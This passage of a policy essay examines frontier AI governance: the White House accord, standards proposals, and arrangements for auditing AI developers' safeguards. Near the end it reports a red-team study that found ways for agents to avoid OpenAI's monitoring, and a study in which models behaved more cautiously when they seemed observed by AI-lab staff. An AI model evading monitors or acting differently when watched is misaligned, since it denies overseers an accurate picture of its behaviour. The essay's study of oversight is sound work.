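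In practice, the federal government has more power over the developer in the example than California does, because it can hold up a model without showing that anyone broke a rule. In November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose information about the scheme. A developer can't design its safeguards to meet criteria it hasn't seen, and outsiders can't tell whether the government is holding back the most dangerous models or those of companies it dislikes. Some secrecy is reasonable, because detailed test questions about weapons could help an attacker or let a developer train its model to pass. But that doesn't justify withholding the level of risk the government considers too high.

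On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, uses its other name, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, and describes four layers:

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and controls the risks.
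2. An internal team checks that the controls work as intended and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure the company fixes what they find.

This is almost entirely management-based. The exception is part of the first layer, which says companies should ensure that their models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways. Read literally, that part allows no such incidents, and Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had each disclosed at least one before they signed. Like a juice maker, an AI developer could not prove that it had reached zero.

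The weak developer might satisfy all four layers. If "working" means that the controls run as designed, the auditor would confirm that three employees spent an afternoon on the test. If it means that the controls reduce the risk enough, the auditor needs a threshold for "enough", and the accord doesn't set one.

The accord also has no penalties. Duball reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and opposes federal legislation, while Congress is deadlocked. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) notes that the text refers vaguely to possible future laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes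 the move towards self-regulation but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

### Is AI too varied for performance standards?

Coglianese and Crum defend the management-based approach of most of these laws in *Leashes, not guardrails*. They argue that fixed standards suit products that are similar and fail in well-understood ways, because a regulator can then say how to build the product or which test it must pass. AI systems differ in their design, their training data and above all their uses, and they keep changing. No single test covers a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, a social media feed pushing a teenager towards self-harm, and a hiring tool discriminating against women.

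Coglianese and Crum also argue that a fixed rule can fail to achieve its purpose. If a regulator bans developers from using race as a variable, a model can still learn to discriminate from postal codes, which often correlate with race. The ban might also stop an honest developer from checking for discrimination. Companies know far more about their models than regulators do, so Coglianese and Crum would require each company to manage its own risks under constant human supervision. They compare this to walking a dog on a leash, which lets the dog explore while a person keeps hold of it.

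The argument is strong against a standard for AI in general but weaker against a standard for one kind of harm. Coglianese and Crum accept that a car's AI-assisted brakes could have to pass the same test as any other brakes, because their purpose is narrow. They think general-purpose models are harder to test because people use them for so many things. But a regulator who wants to know how much a model helps a novice make a biological weapon doesn't need to test the model's other uses. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues measures protection against only that kind of misuse.

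Coglianese and Crum could reply that the test result still changes with every new model and jailbreak. That is a good reason to repeat the test often and to be careful about setting a permanent pass mark, but it doesn't show that each company should choose its own.

One of the paper's examples also shows how a leash can fail. In 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona. Its software detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not correctly identify her. The human who was supposed to take over if the system failed was allegedly watching television on her phone. PG&E's auditors were more attentive, but they still approved a plan based on a false record of what was in the ground. Management-based rules depend on how well people manage and check, and there is little evidence yet of how well they do this for frontier AI.

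### Principles first, rules later

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) focuses more on how specific a rule is than on whether it covers means or ends. A principle might state that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, while a specific rule might require developers to test for dangerous capabilities using a particular protocol. Specific rules are easier for companies to follow and cheaper for officials to enforce, but they go out of date and encourage box-ticking.

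Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, having regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers apply them, and urgently building the regulator's expertise. The rules should probably become more specific as people learn what works. The TSA's experience supports starting with principles, because it first gave pipeline operators detailed orders and later backed away from them.

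Schuett and colleagues list seven assumptions behind the recommendation and accept that more specific rules might be better if some of them are wrong. Most are hard to dispute, such as that the risks are poorly understood and that companies' incentives differ from the public interest. The most doubtful is that regulators are better at judging whether a company's practices are adequate than at writing detailed rules. Many building inspectors in New Zealand and some pipeline inspectors in the United States were not equipped to make such judgements. A regulator with too few experts may do better to write one good rule than to make many separate judgements.

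The assumption that safety practices are still new has also become less true since 2024. Nobody could have written a sensible rule about classifiers for biological weapons then. After Anthropic's lapse with its contractors' chats, regulators could now easily write a rule requiring developers to check regularly that their safeguards cover all users, and it would be hard to object to.

The EU comes closest to this approach. The Act contains broad duties, the Code makes them more specific, and formal technical standards are supposed to follow. The American states have adopted only part of the approach. They let developers write the details without first requiring them to meet a principle such as keeping the risk reasonable.

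### Binding minimum standards

ARI wants the federal government to decide what counts as an adequate framework. Its proposal would cover developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to meet federal minimum standards in five areas: weapons of mass destruction, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and AI systems that act outside human control. For each area, a developer would have to explain how it tests for the risk, why those tests are sufficient, and what result would require it to act.

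The regulator would update the standards regularly and could never allow a lower margin of safety than before. Once one developer showed that a stronger safeguard was feasible, the regulator could require it of everyone, and it could also demand more than any company had yet achieved. The proposal would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, and states could set stricter rules.

The best argument for this is the example of the developer with the afternoon test. A law that lets companies choose their own level of safety can't do anything about a company that sets it too low, and competition gives companies a reason to do so. ARI can also point out that the government is already stopping releases, so companies would benefit from knowing the criteria. Its proposal would also give companies protection that Anthropic did not have in June. An emergency order would lapse after 72 hours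 unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

The main objection is that ARI doesn't specify the minimum. Its regulator would have to decide how many hours a safeguard should hold off an attacker, or how many expected deaths are tolerable, and the developers themselves have avoided answering such questions. If the regulator chose a poor measure, the rule against lowering standards could make the mistake hard to undo. English officials kept Class 0 for cladding for decades although it measured the wrong thing. ARI would allow the regulator to relax a technical standard as long as the public was no less safe, but showing this would require a reliable measure of safety, which the regulator would lack.

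ARI also proposes that when people disagree about whether a safeguard is adequate, the developer should stop until they resolve it. Because the evidence is so uncertain, they could disagree about almost every release, which could cause long delays like those at England's building regulator.

These are good reasons for modest standards at first, but a regulator doesn't need to know the exact level of acceptable risk to reject an afternoon of testing by three employees. It could begin by requiring evidence, such as a minimum number of hours of attacks by skilled outsiders, with all results published or filed, including failures. The rule would be partly prescriptive, and companies might treat the minimum as enough, but it would still exclude the worst frameworks. After a few years, the regulator would have comparable results from several developers to base a limit on.

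## Who checks that AI safeguards are adequate

A compliance check examines whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework that, before each release, its filters will block at least 95% of a fixed set of 1,000 dangerous requests. If an auditor reruns the test and the filters block 962, the developer passes the check.

An adequacy check tests whether following the framework makes the risk low enough. A second examiner notices that all 1,000 requests are in plain English. She has a skilled tester reword 100 of them, and 70 get past the safeguards. Because attackers also reword their requests, the developer fails the adequacy check even though it did everything it promised.

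The auditor needed only a clear promise and access to the filters, while the examiner also had to know how attackers work and how much risk is too much. ARI, the advocacy group that wants binding federal standards, would require both checks but let private firms do only the compliance check, because it thinks the government should never delegate a judgement that shapes public policy. Under its plan, a framework is adequate if it meets the federal minimum standards in force, so the framework in the example would pass if the government had adopted the 95% test as its minimum. ARI therefore also wants examiners' findings to be used in writing the next version of the standards.

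### Who hires the checker

Governments, companies and researchers have set up or proposed several ways of checking developers:

| Arrangement | Who chooses and pays | Access | What becomes public | After a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK and US government institutes | The government | What the developer agrees to give | The institute's own reports | The developer decides what to fix |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic chose METR, which did a September evaluation unpaid | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk staff | METR's reports, minus redactions in set categories | Anthropic decides what to fix |
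| Four assessors at OpenAI | OpenAI chose them | An agreed scope for each | The assessors' reports, but OpenAI can redact them and request delays | OpenAI decides what to fix |
| Illinois audits, from 2028 | The developer | All material reasonably needed for the audit | A summary and a redacted report | The attorney general can seek penalties |
| Licensed private regulators (proposed) | The developer, from a list of licensed firms | Depends on the licence | Depends on the licence | The private regulator acts, and the government can revoke its licence |
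| ARI's final phase (proposed) | The developer chooses one verifier and the government another, and developers pay into a fund | Models and safety practices | Frameworks and risk reports, but not necessarily examiners' findings | The government can impose penalties |

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, do not depend on developers for funding. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that their pre-release tests have found safety problems that developers then fixed. Neither institute is a regulator that can fine a developer, although the US government has used other powers to hold back models.

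### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, would get access similar to an employee's. They have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in categories fixed in advance, such as customer data and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

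These terms are much better than those METR had earlier in the year. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published summary. For Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview, and had ten business days to run its own tests. Anthropic could review and edit the text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

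Anthropic compares the new arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The access may be similar, but a bank can't dismiss its examiners. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has.

Anthropic has also hired the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture will test models and their safeguards, and that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. METR has more access and broader rights to publish than Anthropic's other evaluators.

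OpenAI followed in November with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described outside assessments as a way to confirm, or add evidence to, claims about a model's abilities and safeguards. An assessor who starts from the company's claims, within a scope agreed with the company, may never look at a risk the company overlooked. PG&E's auditors had the same problem when they worked from the utility's list of threats.

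### Audits under state law

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance with the state's act. The audit covers only compliance, so an auditor could approve the developer with the 95% test without having anyone reword any requests.

The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the final text, bars the developer and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other and prohibits the auditor's fee from depending on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and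 a redacted copy. The attorney general also gets the redacted copy, which makes it harder for the state to judge whether the redactions hide anything important.

Under the final law, the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins (2026). The audit clause in the engrossed version doesn't require developers to change auditors, so a developer could keep a lenient one for years.

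Other states are preparing for audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws, one to develop standards for auditors and the other to create a public register and ban unregistered people from selling AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system. A register can keep out people with no relevant skills, but it doesn't set the level of safety that skilled auditors should require.

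### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, propose licensing private firms to regulate AI. The government would set the required results, and each developer would have to buy the services of a licensed regulator, which would write detailed rules and check that its clients followed them. Because developers could choose their regulator, regulators would compete to find cheaper ways of achieving the results. They could also pay staff more than a government agency could, and change their rules faster. A regulator whose clients missed the government's targets could lose its licence.

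The proposal is a performance-based standard for regulators and, like other such standards, it is hard to verify. Competition rewards good regulators only if the government can tell whose clients are safe. New Zealand let builders choose between certifiers and took years to find out that the walls leaked. Failures to prevent rare disasters would take even longer to discover. In the invented example of biological misuse, the guarded model had a 55% chance of a decade without a successful attack. If a lax regulator let the risk double, the chance would still be 30%. During such a decade, the lax regulator would look as good as a stricter one and cost less, so developers would have good reason to choose it.

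Hadfield and Clark's model would work better for common harms, such as fraud or faulty medical advice, because the government could compare the results of different regulators within a year or two. For catastrophic misuse, the government would have to judge regulators by an indirect measure, such as how long their clients' safeguards withstand attacks by the government's own testers. To do that, it would need much of the expertise that the scheme was supposed to let it buy.

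### ARI's three phases

ARI would start with government examiners because it sees no healthy market for independent verifiers yet. The examiners would test the models and inspect each developer's safety practices. Both are necessary because testing can reveal that a model has crossed a danger threshold and the developer hasn't responded, while an inspection can reveal that the developer never ran a promised test.

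In the second phase, a private verifier chosen by the developer would examine each area of risk alongside the government. In the third, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another. An area would move to the next phase only after the regulator certified that there were enough competent verifiers, and the government would always do some examinations itself. ARI accepts that a market for private verifiers may never develop, in which case the plan would stay in its first phase.

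Having two examiners helps the regulator detect leniency. If the verifiers that developers choose keep passing companies that the other examiners fail, the regulator can investigate and withdraw a verifier's accreditation. ARI would also limit the share of a verifier's revenue that could come from one developer, rotate examiners and restrict staff moves between verifiers and developers. Verifiers might get some protection from lawsuits at first, but not once the public depended on their work.

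This proposal is the most complete, and the only one that gives someone other than the developer both the job of judging whether safeguards are adequate and the power to act on that judgment. It depends on Congress passing a law and on the government hiring people whom AI companies also want. The American pipeline regulator was short of staff for years because it had to compete with industry for the same people.

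### Four levels of assurance

How much an auditor can conclude depends on how much she has seen. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels, with rough estimates of cost:

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks or months of querying the model, with some internal information | Three weeks of tests found no sign that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between documents and practice, and systems nobody mentioned | $300,000–$600,000 |
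| 2, moderate | Months, with internal safety documents, samples of logs and staff interviews | The company's test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Problems in areas she did not sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years, with full access to models and decisions and continuous monitoring | The company has carried out no secret training run above an agreed size | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
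| 4, very high | Continuous, with several teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | The company is keeping to agreed limits, even if it is trying to cheat | Ways of cheating that no one has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

At the first level, the auditor mostly relies on what the company tells her. At the second, she relies on evidence she has gathered herself, but still assumes that nobody is deceiving her. An audit that made this assumption could have missed Celotex's hidden boards. Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for frontier AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They think the third is very difficult today and the fourth is not yet feasible.

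METR's ten days with Mythos 5.1 resemble the first level. METR's new access at Anthropic is closer to the second level, and goes beyond it in some ways.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can mislead people about the rest. A company may run many versions of a model, some with weaker safeguards than the public one, as Anthropic did when its contractors' chats had no bioweapon filters.

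A higher assurance level makes the auditor surer of her findings, but it doesn't mean that the company is safer. She could conclude with high assurance that its safeguards are inadequate. The paper's four example conclusions are about what a model can do or whether the company did what it said, not whether the risk is low enough. Brundage and colleagues accept that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, and the levels don't supply them. Many of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in the demand for audits, though the paper openly describes what a cheap audit would miss.

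### What METR found

METR's published reviews of Anthropic deal mostly with the risk that AI will speed up or take over AI research rather than with safeguards against misuse. They are still good evidence of what an outsider can find in a developer's safety argument.

In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model automating research. A compliance auditor might have recorded only that Anthropic had written the report. METR (2026) reviewed the evidence and found it inadequate, though it agreed with the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests. On the report's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions, and found that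 Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which examined the August report, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic wrote in the public version of its report that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. The public statement was defensible, but more reassuring than the view of Anthropic's own staff.

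Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models, so METR's review may not have prompted the statement.

Two researchers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reports that they found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also found that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI now monitors all such runs for its most capable models. The outside check led to a better safeguard, although OpenAI was free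 to ignore the finding.

### Too few auditors, and too close to the client

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because otherwise nobody can audit the roles left out. He adds in Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none.

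Six METR staff are far too few for a company like Anthropic by Chiodo's standard. That standard seems too strict, because two researchers found the gap in OpenAI's monitoring in only three weeks, but a small team can't show that there are no other serious faults. Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor bring in specialists, and Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity. The money should help, although people will need time to gain experience.

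Independence is harder to secure. Chiodo worries that evaluators who work inside a company will go to staff drinks and make friends with the people they are supposed to criticise. Lilian Edwards, a professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them.

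Accenture has a different conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the firm but says pooled or government funding would be better. ARI's limit on revenue from one developer would hardly affect Accenture, because even all of Anthropic's $1 billion would bring in only $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so bad news about AI safety could hurt its other work. A fund like ARI's would not remove that conflict, and a regulator would have to look at everything a verifier sells.

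METR has published criticism of Anthropic's evidence and of OpenAI's monitoring, which is some reassurance. But an evaluator that depends on a company's invitation may still avoid some disputes, and outsiders can't see which ones. Rotating evaluators would make friendships with company staff less close, but it would also replace people who had just learned how the company works.

### Verdicts without the evidence

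In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says it could freely share its main conclusions about how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

Redaction is sometimes justified. If METR had published a recipe for faster AI research, rivals could have used it, and a detailed account of a safeguard's weak points could help attackers. So Chiodo goes too far in thinking that a company that reserves the right to redact has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the company can't redact a finding just because it is unfavourable. METR also listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know what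 kind of evidence is missing.

Even so, readers have to trust METR's judgement, because they can't repeat its reasoning, and METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. That seems the best answer, because a regulator can check the reasoning without publishing it. Illinois should give its attorney general the right to see the full report.

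### Models that change faster than audits

METR published its evaluation of Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 ten weeks later. An annual audit could be several models out of date before the next audit begins. Brundage and colleagues warn that a new tool or a change to a filter can make a finding misleading within days or weeks.

One proposal is to set how often each check happens by how quickly its subject changes. An auditor might review a company's management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine each new model when the company releases it, and use automated monitoring for filters and settings that can change overnight. Each audit report would list the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and the conclusions would lapse when those conditions changed. The FDA's juice rule similarly requires a processor to revalidate its plan after any change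 that could affect it.

Automated monitoring can confirm that a filter is running on every chat, but not that it stops a new kind of attack. Auditors need fresh red-team tests to check that, and the model may respond differently to auditors than to other people. Krywko describes an August 2026 study by Transluce, which gave models the same tasks while varying who they seemed to be working for. The effects were small on average, but models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI lab. An embedded evaluator using a company account could therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does. Chiodo recommends sampling what models do when nothing indicates to them that they are being watched, which embedded evaluators are well placed to do. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, replies that such samples don't help anyone anticipate problems that have not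 happened yet.
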